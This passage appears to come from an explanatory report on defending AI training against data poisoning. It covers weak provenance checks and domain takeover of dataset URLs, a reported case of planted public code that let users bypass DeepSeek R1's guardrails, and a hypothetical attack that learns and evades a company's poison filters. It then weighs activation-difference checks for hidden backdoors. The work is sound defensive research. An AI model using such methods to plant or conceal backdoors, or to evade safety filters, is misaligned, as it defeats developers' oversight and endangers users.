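However, a signature does not show that the contents are harmless. If an attacker steals a supplier's key or bribes its staff, the poisoned data will arrive with a valid signature. Records of web addresses are even weaker evidence. ServiceNow cites research showing that an attacker can buy web domains from which developers collect images, and then replace the contents. The address stays the same, so a developer would notice the change only if it had also recorded a fingerprint of the original file.

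Much pretraining text has no trusted supplier. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. They also describe a hypothetical attack in which foreign agents steal engineers' passwords, learn what an AI company's filters miss and publish poison that will get past them. An accurate log of data sources would show only that the poison came from a public code collection, like millions of harmless files. In the hypothetical attack, better access controls could still have kept the filters secret.

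Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that defenders would have a strong advantage if AI companies tracked all their training data in a tamper-proof way, audited the finished models and prevented anyone from swapping them. Its author calls it a rough note and suspects that leading companies currently do only the auditing reliably. The note also recommends extra caution with data generated partway through training, since an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor harmless-looking examples to it.

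### Comparing a model before and after training

A company that fine-tunes a model usually still has the original, so it can look for changes in the model instead of in the data. It would run the same ordinary texts through both versions and subtract the activations in a chosen layer:

Δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x)

If Δ(x) points in a similar direction for many unrelated texts, the model has learned something general from fine-tuning, perhaps a preference for one politician. In principle, this comparison could reveal poisoning even when each training example looks normal, because it measures the examples' combined effect.

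The successful comparisons described so far, by Parekh and in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used the models' parameters instead of their activations. They are encouraging, but they don't show that comparing activations would find a backdoor. A backdoor may barely change how the model processes text without the trigger, so Δ(x) could look normal for every text the company tries. Forethought lists as an open question whether any method of inspecting a model's internals can reliably detect a hidden loyalty without the password that triggers it.

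Ordinary fine-tuning also changes activations, so the company has to separate the changes it wanted from those it didn't. Comparing several models trained on different suppliers' data could help, as in Narang and colleagues' second rule. But if the poison was in the pretraining text, the original model contains it too, and subtracting its activations from the fine-tuned model's may remove the evidence.
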